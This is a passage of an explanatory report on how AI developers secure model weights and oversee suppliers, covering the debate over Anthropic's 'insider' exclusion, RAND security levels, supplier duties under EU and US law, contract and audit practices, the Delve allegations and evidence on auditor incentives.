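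Clinton then told him that a policy change on 14 May 2025, which excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers covered by the standard, dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that Habryka's scenario was out of scope. He doubted that cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft while AI was anywhere near its current abilities.

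These replies defend the promise in different ways, but they are compatible. Anthropic might require its hosts to keep out criminals and terrorists, as Clinton's first reply suggests, while accepting that its promise doesn't cover the hosts' own executives.

The policy defined a sophisticated insider as an insider who has access to systems that process model weights, or who can request that access. But it never fully defined "insider". Habryka took the word to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors as well. Karnofsky thought it could include people at other companies, and pointed to a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency.

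Suppose Alder, the invented developer from earlier, keeps its weights at Elm, the invented cloud company, and has copied this part of Anthropic's policy. A technician at Elm steals the weights from a machine he is allowed to repair. If only Alder's staff count as insiders, the technician is an outside thief and Alder has broken its promise, but if anyone with access to the machines counts, Alder never promised to stop him.

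A third reading, between these two, counts someone as an insider only if they have permission to access the weights themselves. The technician had permission only to repair the machine, so Alder's promise would cover him. Karnofsky later explained that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and that he did not know why the policy referred to access to systems. On his reading, therefore, the promise seems to cover many of the hosts' staff. He guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but said he was not confident.

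Habryka's argument about the wording is stronger than Karnofsky's. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic justified the May change partly by saying that only a "relatively small number of employees" might be capable of stealing a model. A reader would not expect that sentence to cover other companies' staff. Habryka estimated that the broad definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky disagreed, saying that the insiders at Anthropic would outnumber those at its partners.

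Still, security specialists often use "insider" for anyone an organisation trusts with access, because a contractor with a key card can do as much damage as an employee. Anthropic could have written the exclusion meaning "insider" in this sense and not noticed how others would read it. A one-sentence definition would have prevented most of the dispute.

### What outsiders cannot check

Agreeing on what "insider" means would settle whether Anthropic had promised to stop a host's staff from taking the weights, but not whether it could. That depends on how the machines protect their memory, who can log in, and whether anyone would notice unusual copying, details that almost nobody outside the companies knows.

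Amazon says its Nitro servers give its own staff no way to read a customer's data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the system and found no gap in that claim. This counts against Habryka's fourth premise, because someone with physical access to a machine may still be unable to read its data. Habryka answered that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long history of defeating its protections. The review covered only Amazon's system, but Google and Microsoft also host Claude.

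Anthropic's internal controls are better documented. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) includes plans from October 2024 to remove standing access to the weights, require an employee's approval for temporary access, and plant fake weights to catch intruders. These measures are sensible against an employee who goes through Anthropic's systems, but they would do less to stop a host's technician who opens the machine holding the weights.

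Anthropic cannot access the accounts in which Amazon runs Claude on Bedrock, so it has to rely on Amazon to report who has accessed the weights there. Amazon may have agreed to do so in a contract that isn't public.

Anthropic has a reasonable excuse for saying little about its defences, since a full description would help thieves. Its public *Frontier Safety Roadmap* leaves out some details for that reason, although all full-time employees can read the complete version. Clinton's assurance also deserves some weight, because he knew the arrangements and Habryka was inferring them. But when Clinton wrote, the weapons filters had been off on the contractors' platforms for about six months. Those filters were a different kind of safeguard on a different system, so their absence doesn't contradict him, but it does show that Anthropic could be wrong about which of its protections were running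 where.

Keeping the weights in-house would not necessarily make them safe. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found that neither AI developers nor existing data centres are secure enough to stop theft by a state. A small developer might well guard its weights less carefully than Amazon does.

### Current policies and RAND's security levels

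Karnofsky promised to push for clarification in the next version of the policy, but he doubted that the policy should have been so specific. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The version in force since July no longer lists the attackers that Anthropic commits to stopping. The company says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and report on them. A senior official must also check major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, against the policy. The policy does not specify what a cloud host must do.

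Habryka had suggested openly exempting the large cloud companies, replacing the word "insider", or at least defining it. The rewritten policy mostly avoids the problem by committing Anthropic to less. That will make it harder for critics to show that Anthropic has broken the policy and for customers to tell what it protects them from.

For more dangerous models, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but says it cannot commit to this on its own. The term comes from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, on securing model weights. The report ranks defences by the attackers they can probably stop.

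| Level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable cyber organisations, such as leading states' agencies |
| SL5 | Those organisations' top-priority operations |

A security level describes how well the weights are protected, so a developer that wants SL4 needs SL4 at every site that holds a usable copy. If one host is only at SL2, so is the developer, however secure its own offices are. RAND also recommends keeping all copies on a limited number of closely monitored systems, authorising fewer people to access them, and using confidential computing.

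Anthropic's recommendation for the most capable models makes an exception for companies under a credible, industry-wide safety regime, which would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. This could matter a great deal for hosts, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own models. The exception could therefore remove the attackers Habryka had in mind from the list of threats. That would be reasonable if an outside body enforced the regime, but less so if it relied only on the companies' promises.

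Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework also used RAND's levels and recommended one for each dangerous capability. Google runs its own data centres, so it doesn't have to trust a rival with Gemini's weights the way Anthropic trusts Google with Claude's. OpenAI's 2025 framework required stronger security controls for models that reached its "High" capability level. Because Microsoft and Amazon also run OpenAI's models, those controls need to work on their machines as well as on OpenAI's.

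RAND's advice to limit the number of copies of model weights is difficult to follow for any developer that sells through several clouds. Each new platform and region brings in customers who want the model close to their own data, but it may also mean more machines to guard and more staff the developer doesn't know.

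## What must developers check about their suppliers under the law?

Anthropic was able to change its own security policy after critics disputed the wording, but it can't change the law. Of the main laws that apply to AI developers, only the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) clearly extends its requirements from contractors to their subcontractors. Most of the newer AI laws instead require developers to publish descriptions of what they do, and these descriptions cover suppliers in only a line or two.

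| Law | Main duty concerning suppliers | Whom it binds | Applies from | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 28 | Choose reliable processors and pass the same duties down | Anyone who decides how to use personal data, and firms that handle it for them | 25 May 2018 | National data protection authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 25(4) | Agree in writing on information and help | Makers of high-risk AI systems and their suppliers | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for regulated products | National authorities; the EU's AI Office for systems a company builds on its own model |
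| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Document training data and publish a summary | Providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | AI Office, since 2 August 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | State whether training data was bought or licensed | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | 1 January 2026 | None named; probably the state attorney general |
| California SB 53 | Describe the use of outside assessors and the protection of weights | Mainly developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 | State attorney general |
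| California SB 361 | Disclose sales of personal data to AI developers | Data brokers | 1 January 2026 | California Privacy Protection Agency |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Large developers, much as in SB 53 | 1 January 2027 | State attorney general |
| US FTC Act, Section 5 | Make no deceptive claims, including about suppliers' work | Most businesses | 1938, for deceptive practices | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |

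### A duty that passes down the chain

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. When Alder, the invented developer, sends its users' chats to Birch for review, Alder is the controller and Birch is a processor. Birch's subcontractor, Cedar, is a sub-processor. Article 28 regulates this arrangement as follows:

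1. Alder may use only processors that provide "sufficient guarantees" that they will handle the data lawfully.
2. Alder and Birch must sign a binding agreement. White & Case list its required terms, under which Birch must follow Alder's documented instructions, keep the data secure and bind its staff to confidentiality.
3. Birch needs Alder's written authorisation before it hires Cedar. If Alder has given a general authorisation, Birch must announce any new subcontractor in advance.
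4. Birch must impose the same data protection duties on Cedar. If Cedar fails to meet them, Birch remains fully liable to Alder.
5. Birch must let Alder, or an auditor Alder chooses, inspect its work.

Article 28 is in effect a flow-down clause that the companies can't negotiate away. In a 2024 opinion, the EDPB, the board of European data protection regulators, concluded that controllers should always have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available, however low the risk. Alder would have to know about Cedar and any firm Cedar hired, though how thoroughly Alder checks each one can depend on the risk.

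Article 28 covers only personal data that someone handles on the controller's behalf, so it doesn't apply to model weights or secret test questions. A broker that sells Alder a finished dataset is normally a controller itself, so Alder has no Article 28 right to inspect the broker, though it still needs a lawful basis for using the data.

### Written agreements under the AI Act

Article 25(4) of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The maker of such a system and any third party that supplies an AI model, tools, services, components or processes for it must specify in writing the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply with the Act. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that the duty applies to input suppliers as well as the companies that make and use the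 systems.

The duty was due to start in August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed it (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The amendments, published on EUR-Lex, also added AI models to the list by name and introduced fines for breaches of Article 25(4).

Suppose a recruitment company uses Alder's model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The recruitment company makes the high-risk system and Alder is its supplier, so the two need a written agreement. Birch labelled some of Alder's training data but has no dealings with the recruitment company. The article doesn't clearly require Alder to make a similar agreement with Birch, although Alder may need one to provide the information it has promised.

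Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The exemption is sensible, since volunteers can't negotiate with every company that downloads their code. But intruders reached Mercor through LiteLLM, which is free and open-source, so the article would probably not have required an agreement covering it.

The new fines may also leave out some suppliers. They apply to "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator does not clearly include an annotation contractor. The European Commission's *Article 25* page notes that the AI Office may publish model contract terms, but companies would not have to use them.

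### What developers must disclose about bought data

Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires much more detail about some sources than others:

| Source of data | What the public learns |
|---|---|
| The developer's own crawler, or one working for it | The crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
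| Large public datasets | The name and a link |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images or something else |
| Other private datasets | The name if it is publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Synthetic data made for the developer | The name of the generating model, if it is on the market |
| Labels that the developer commissioned from people | A narrative description |

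If Alder crawls a newspaper's website heavily, it has to list the newspaper's domain, but if it buys the same articles from a broker in a dataset that isn't publicly known, it can describe them as "English-language news". The Commission says that it limited these disclosures to protect trade secrets, and that rightsholders who license their work already know about the deal. That is a good reason to ask for little about licensed data, but not about data bought from brokers, because the authors may not know about the sale.

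The rule on synthetic data is more useful, because a developer that commissions synthetic data has to find out which model its supplier used. But the rule covers only data made on the developer's behalf. A ready-made synthetic dataset seems to count as an ordinary private dataset, so the developer only has to mention that the content is synthetic.

Regulators can ask for more information. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a form in which developers describe, in a recommended 300 words, how they annotated their data and how they obtained the rights to data from third parties. Only the AI Office and national authorities may see this answer, and only if they request it, so the AI Office could ask Anthropic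 who sold it its private datasets, but an author could not.

Models released before August 2025 don't need a summary until 2 August 2027. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, their developers may leave gaps if information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve, as long as they explain why. This concession is realistic because records often go missing, but it also means that a developer with poor records has less to disclose.

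The AI Office can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It does not check whether a developer trained on particular works.

### The deleted check on third-party datasets

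Earlier drafts of the code would have made developers ask about data that others had collected. The second draft called for copyright due diligence on third-party datasets, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reduced this to "reasonable efforts" to find out whether the collector's crawler had obeyed robots.txt. A developer could have done this by reading the collector's website or asking the collector, and would not have had to verify the answer.

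The final code, published in July 2025, contains no such measure. COMMUNIA took part in the drafting, and its *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the chair had told participants he was thinking of dropping the measure because of criticism "from all categories of stakeholders". COMMUNIA does not describe the criticism. Rightsholders may have found the measure too weak, and developers may have found it too burdensome. If so, deleting it satisfied only the developers.

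Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, developers can buy datasets without asking detailed questions about how the seller collected them, which William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* calls a "practical blind spot". They do so at their own risk, because the final copyright chapter published by the European Commission states that EU copyright law still applies to content that third parties have scraped. The code also covers crawlers that work on a developer's behalf, so a company that signed it could not blame a supplier's crawler, as Perplexity did.

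The code's safety chapter, which covers only the most advanced models, is stricter about people. According to ASIS International, it requires background checks on employees and contractors, and limits on who may enter the data centres that hold model weights. But requiring a check does not ensure that it is done well, as Anthropic found with its vendors' vetting.

### California and New York

California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary has to cover the datasets' sources or owners, whether the datasets contain personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them, though a yes is enough for the last item.

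Developers can describe their training data truthfully and still reveal little. On their websites, OpenAI refers to "third-party partnerships" and Anthropic to "non-public datasets obtained from businesses". Both phrases could cover a newspaper's archive or a broker's file. They don't name sources or owners, so a photographer could not use them to find out whether a broker had sold her pictures. If courts accept descriptions like these as a high-level summary, AB 2013 will add little to what the public already knows. xAI sued California over the law in December 2025, arguing that it forces companies to give away trade secrets.

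SB 361 now requires data brokers, the sellers in these sales, to report in their annual California registration whether they sold consumers' data to a generative AI developer or shared it with one in the past year. Comparing the registry with developers' summaries might expose some omissions, but brokers don't have to name the buyer. Californians can also ask all registered brokers to delete their data with a single request. A broker must pass that request on to its contractors, but usually not to a developer that has already bought a copy, because the developer is a customer.

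SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks from models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess risks and how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. Because this covers both groups, it avoids the dispute over who counts as an insider. But SB 53 sets no minimum level of security and doesn't require developers to use outside assessors.

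The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. This exemption would probably protect a developer that honestly overlooked a problem on a contractor's platform, but one that deliberately avoided looking would have a weaker defence.

A company can also choose which of its promises to include in its framework. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, and describes its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy would not necessarily violate the compliance framework, though a false public statement about catastrophic risk could still be illegal.

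New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them.

### When the promise itself is untrue

The FTC can act against a developer for false promises even without an AI law. Its most relevant case was against GMR Transcription, a California company that told customers its systems were secure. GMR sent customers' recordings to a contractor in India, which passed them to individual typists. The contractor stored the transcripts, including medical notes, on a server that anyone could reach, and a search engine indexed them. The FTC alleged that GMR had neither required the contractor to take basic precautions nor checked whether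 it did. GMR settled in 2014 and accepted regular outside audits for 20 years.

The FTC has also challenged claims about training data. IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, advertised that it had trained its system on millions of faces. According to the FTC's 2024 complaint, the company had images of only about 100,000 people and used software to create variants of those images.

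In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition from outside vendors without testing its accuracy, even though one vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. Staff wrongly treated customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for five years.

These cases show that a company can be responsible for its statements even when a vendor's failure made them untrue. However, the cases settled, so no court tested the FTC's reasoning. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, only for breaking the order that follows.

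### Who is liable when a subcontractor leaks chats?

Suppose Alder has promised to keep its users' chats confidential and secure. A supervisor at Cedar puts 20,000 of the chats in an online folder that anyone with the link can open, and a stranger downloads them. Some of the users live in France and some in California.

For the French users, the GDPR requires Cedar to tell Birch about the leak without undue delay, and Birch to tell Alder. Alder then has 72 hours from when it becomes aware of the leak to notify the data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, Alder must also tell the users. Cedar would break the law by keeping quiet, but the regulator could still hear about the leak weeks late because Alder's 72 hours would not have started.

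A French user who suffers harm can claim compensation from Alder, without having to work out which of the three companies made the mistake. Alder must pay unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible. It can then try to recover the money from Birch, which is liable to Alder for Cedar's failures. If the chats came instead from a bank whose staff used Alder's business product, the bank would normally be the controller, so Alder would report the leak to the bank, and the bank would notify the regulator.

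The Californian users may not be told, because the state's breach law applies to particular combinations of data, such as a name with a medical condition or a bank account number with its access code. A chat in which someone confesses to an affair would not count. Since January 2026, companies have had 30 days to tell people affected by a breach that the law covers.

SB 53 would not require anyone to report the leak, because its reporting duty covers incidents such as a catastrophe or a loss of control that injures someone. AB 2013 and the EU's training summary don't require a report either. If the FTC learned about the leak, it could pursue Alder for an untrue promise, as it did GMR, particularly if Alder had never checked how Cedar stored the chats.

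### Can the contractor's staff report a problem?

A Cedar employee might notice the open folder before anyone outside does. Whether she can safely report it depends mostly on where she works.

European law offers the broadest protection. The EU's whistleblower directive covers people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, including when they report concerns about data protection or the AI Act. The AI Office also runs a reporting tool for "people working with providers", according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But she may find European protection hard to use if Cedar employs and dismisses her in Nairobi.

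SB 53's whistleblower protection would not cover her. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes that SB 53 protects reports of violations and of specific, substantial dangers to the public. But the law covers only a developer's employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version of the bill also covered contractors and subcontractors. California's general whistleblower law could still protect a Cedar employee in the state from retaliation by Cedar.

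New York's general law also covers individual independent contractors, so it could protect a freelance reviewer Alder hired directly. It is less clear whether the law would protect a Cedar employee if Alder responded to her report by telling Birch to take her off the project.

Developers could open their own reporting channels to these workers without waiting for a law. Anthropic describes three internal channels, one of them anonymous, but doesn't say whether anyone besides its employees can use them. It learned from an outside tip that contractors were misusing Mythos Preview.

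## What do contracts, certificates and supplier audits prove?

OpenAI's supplier code, updated in October, gives these workers an address where they can report concerns anonymously, and forbids suppliers from discouraging such reports (OpenAI, 2026). But a worker several contracts away from OpenAI may never have heard of the code. Developers therefore learn about their suppliers mostly from the suppliers and from auditors the suppliers hire.

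### What OpenAI's supplier terms require

OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) require every supplier to have an independent auditor review its security at least once a year. Suppliers of online services must also arrange yearly penetration tests, in which outside specialists try to break in. OpenAI can send questionnaires, which suppliers must make "commercially reasonable efforts" to complete. It can also inspect a supplier's records and premises with reasonable notice, up to a year after the contract ends.

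The same terms contain a flow-down clause, which requires suppliers to hold their subcontractors to security terms at least as strict as OpenAI's. Those terms include the clause itself, so each tier of suppliers should bind the next. Suppliers must also name every critical sub-supplier if OpenAI asks.

The October code covers much more than security. Suppliers must keep provenance records, get approval for AI tools that handle OpenAI's data, and never use that data to train models. They may not pass off a model's output as human work. If Alder had such a code, the reseller who sold it "expert-reviewed" accounting problems would have broken it by concealing that a chatbot wrote them. The code also requires limits on annotators' exposure to distressing material and psychological support for those who need it. OpenAI had treated this as Sama's responsibility in Kenya.

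These are good terms, but the yearly outside audit covers only security, so the auditor has no reason to ask whether a photographer agreed to the sale of her pictures. Unless OpenAI requests the provenance records and reads them, it is relying on the supplier's word.

OpenAI's right to inspect suppliers may also be narrower than it looks. Its data terms for suppliers allow an audit when the law or a regulator requires one, or when OpenAI reasonably believes that the supplier has broken the terms (OpenAI, 2023). These terms prevail over conflicting parts of the agreement, so a supplier could argue that OpenAI needs one of these reasons before it inspects how the supplier handles data. OpenAI must normally give ten business days' notice, unless it suspects a breach. The supplier has to help with the audit for free, although OpenAI makes the customer pay when OpenAI is the supplier.

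The data terms also require suppliers to list their subprocessors and give 30 days' notice before adding one. OpenAI can object for any reason. Under such terms, Alder would have learned about Cedar before Cedar received any chats, provided Birch was honest.

Another clause bars a supplier that suffers a breach from telling anyone except OpenAI about it without OpenAI's written consent. There are exceptions for law enforcement, where the law requires it, and for other customers whose own information was involved. Clauses like this may be one reason the public hears so little about what the labs lose when a contractor is hacked.

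Microsoft also checks suppliers every year. Microsoft says new suppliers that handle personal or confidential data, or AI systems, cannot start work until they complete the process. Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) puts the current list at 63 requirements, including a section on AI systems. Many suppliers appear to assess themselves, but Microsoft's *Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance Program* requires a yearly independent assessment for subprocessors and accepts certain ISO certificates instead.

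The table compares the usual practices. The first four come from contracts, and the last three are standard examinations by outside auditors.

| Practice | Who pays | What somebody examines | Period | What stays unexamined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The supplier, in staff time | The supplier's own answers | The day it answers, often repeated yearly | Whether the answers are true |
| Flow-down clause | The supplier, which may raise its price | Nothing; the clause only creates a duty | The length of the contract | Whether the subcontractor complies |
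| Audit right | Depends on the contract | Records and premises | Whenever the customer uses the right | Everything, if the customer never does |
| List of subprocessors | The supplier | Names, locations and tasks | Until the next change | What those firms do with the data |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The supplier | A sample of evidence that security measures worked | Usually 3 to 12 months | Systems and subcontractors outside the stated scope |
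| ISO 27001 certificate | The supplier | How the company manages information security | Three years, with yearly visits | Most day-to-day operations between visits |
| ISO 42001 certificate | The supplier | How the company manages its AI systems | Three years, with yearly visits | Whether a particular model behaves safely |

### Inside a SOC 2 report

SOC 2 is the examination American customers most often ask for. A certified public accountant examines a company's controls, the measures it takes to protect customers' data. The examination can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period.

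Auditors can't check everything, so they test samples. Suppose 2,000 annotators leave Birch in one year. Birch has promised to disable each person's login within a day, as OpenAI's terms require, but it fails to disable 40 of the logins. An auditor who checks 25 departures at random has about a 60% chance of seeing no failures (0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60). The auditor could honestly report that the control had worked in every case tested, even though 40 former workers could still log in.

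The audited company also describes the system that the auditor will examine, and it can leave its subcontractors out of that description. Accountants call this the carve-out method. Birch's report could state that it excludes Cedar, and Alder would then need a separate report on Cedar. A purchasing department that reads only the auditor's opinion might miss the exclusion.

An ISO 27001 auditor mainly checks whether a company has a working process for finding and reducing security risks. ISO 42001 applies a similar approach to AI, covering subjects including data handling, supplier oversight and human supervision, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes AI Security Audit Again With Zero Issues*. Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, passed recertification in March 2026 with no findings. That result reflects well on Copilot's risk process, but it doesn't show customers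 how often Copilot gives dangerous answers.

These examinations still have some value. A company that has to show an auditor its list of departed staff will probably keep a better list. Certificates also spare suppliers from explaining their backups separately to hundreds of customers. Problems arise when a customer treats an auditor's opinion about security controls as evidence that a promise about consent, human labour or deletion has been kept.

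### NIST's advice on suppliers' suppliers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses the lower tiers of the supply chain in *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-161), revised in 2022. NIST acknowledges that a buyer sees, understands and controls less at each successive tier. It advises organisations to identify the products and services whose loss would harm them most, then trace the suppliers behind them.

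For many of the controls in its guide, NIST tells organizations to require the main contractor to adopt the control and pass it on to relevant subcontractors. It also recommends recording the provenance of components and agreeing in advance who will warn whom about a compromise.

A SOC 2 auditor starts from one company and the system boundary that company has defined. Under NIST's approach, Alder would start from the chats and ask who handles them, which leads to Birch, then Cedar, then whichever cloud company Cedar uses. Alder would be less likely to overlook Cedar this way, though it would still depend on Birch and Cedar to answer truthfully.

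NIST also recommends keeping an inventory of the components inside software. This helps with free libraries, whose developers have signed no contract with the companies that use them. On 24 March 2026, a company with a good inventory could have learned within minutes that it was running one of the malicious versions of LiteLLM, though its passwords might already have been stolen.

The guide is mainly for federal agencies, and private companies can ignore it unless a contract requires them to follow it. It also concerns cybersecurity, so a supplier could follow all of it and still deliver chatbot answers as if people had written them.

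### The allegations against Delve

Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits, and it can introduce them to auditors. In March 2026, an anonymous writer who claims to work for one of Delve's clients accused the company of faking much of this process (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). The writer alleges that Delve drafted auditors' conclusions for them, that audit firms signed nearly identical reports without real checks, and that Delve supplied minutes of board meetings that had never happened.

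The most useful part of the post is the writer's account of being a customer. Delve let the writer's company publish a "trust page" about its security before it had done any work. The page listed a penetration test and data recovery exercises that, according to the writer, never took place. During the sales call, Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 and included an ISO 27001 certificate and a penetration test.

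DeepDelver also admits that the client knew the security policies were inaccurate but adopted them because nobody had time to rewrite them. The client was therefore partly to blame, since it could have refused to sign them.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denied the accusations. Delve said that it issues no reports, that licensed auditors test the controls independently, and that customers can bring their own auditor. It described its minutes and policies as templates for customers to correct. By its account, customers edit a draft report before the auditors test anything. This may have an innocent explanation, because the company under audit normally writes the description of its own system in a SOC 2 report.

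About two weeks later, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, acknowledged in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, halting automation that interacted with audits and offering customers free re-audits. But Kaushik also said that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it in a smear campaign.

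Both accounts could be partly right. A thief can leak genuine documents, and a company has little reason to drop its auditors and halt its automation if both are working well. But these changes don't establish that Delve knowingly produced false reports. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), but that business decision doesn't establish it either. Press accounts from that spring report no ruling by a court, regulator or accounting board.

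One part of the dispute would be fairly easy to settle by comparing reports. Delve said that audit reports overlap because they follow shared standards. That would explain similar headings and controls, but not identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for companies with different risks. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, treats engagements with that kind of duplication as failing its standards, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. In May it advised accountants who review other firms' work to compare several reports, often about five, when they see warning signs, since they can't tell from one report whether it is a copy.

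The AICPA is concerned about the market as a whole. The company under audit is the auditor's client, but a software vendor may now act as an intermediary and send the auditor much of its work. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns that auditors may lose their independence if the vendor sets the fee or the deadline, or sells the audit as part of a package. An auditor who finds too many problems could lose that client and any future referrals from the vendor.

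### Did LiteLLM rely on Delve?

LiteLLM advertised a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate when attackers published the malicious versions. According to TechInformed, TechCrunch reported two days after the attack that Delve had handled the earlier certification work. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, also lists LiteLLM among Delve's clients. So LiteLLM probably relied on Delve, although that alone doesn't make its earlier reports false.

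On 30 March, Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that LiteLLM would seek both certifications again with Vanta, another compliance company, and was looking for independent auditors. The post did not mention Delve. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* later said the recertification was complete, but did not name the auditor or mention ISO 27001.

Even a proper audit might not have prevented the attack on LiteLLM and the theft from Mercor that followed. A careful auditor might have objected to LiteLLM's long-lived publishing credentials, or noticed that its release process did not fix which version of the Trivy scanner to use. But a SOC 2 auditor doesn't have to examine every step of a release process. The attackers released their tampered version of Trivy on 19 March, five days before they attacked LiteLLM. An auditor who had finished on 18 March would have found a company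 running a reputable security scanner, and would probably have counted that in its favour.

SANS points to a second Delve client, Context.ai, that had a security incident. Delve has more than 1,700 customers, so two incidents are weak evidence about its work. Judging that work by incidents would require comparing Delve's clients with similar companies that prepared for their audits another way.

### Auditors in Gujarat

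The best evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from a different industry. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions. The factories used to choose and pay these auditors themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left the system unchanged for about half of them, chosen at random, and changed it for the rest as follows:

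1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers revisited some of the plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), but 59% actually did. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had met the standard. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

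Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the old system gave them a reason to lie and that Gujarat didn't need to find more honest auditors. However, the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one mattered. Random assignment, for example, might achieve much less if nobody repeated the measurements.

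### Factory inspections

For decades, clothing and electronics brands have paid for inspections of their suppliers' factories. Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid instead of the buyer, and when one of them had visited the factory before. All-male teams and teams with less training or experience also reported fewer violations.

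These are correlations from one auditing company's records, and factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the others in ways the researchers could not observe. But the result on payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment, which assigned plants to the new system at random. OpenAI's security terms leave the supplier to hire its own auditor and don't require it to change auditors.

The Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi shows what an audit can miss. In August 2012 it received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes fire safety. About three weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 people. Barred windows and locked exits kept many from escaping. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but an inspector should still have objected to locked exits.

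RINA, the Italian company that issued the certificate, had relied on a local firm to inspect the factory. Brands that trusted the certificate were therefore also trusting RINA's supplier, which they had probably never heard of. The disaster shows that a factory can have a recent certificate from an established company and still have dangers that a visitor could see, though we can't tell from one disaster how often certificates are wrong.

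### What carries over to AI suppliers

The findings about payment and choice should carry over fairly well, because an accountant who depends on Birch for income faces much the same temptation as an engineer who depends on a chemical plant. OpenAI and Anthropic, both customers of Mercor, could for example pay into a common fund and let someone else pick the auditor, which might also cost less than two separate audits. The auditor would see both rivals' secrets, so the labs would need strict rules about what it could share.

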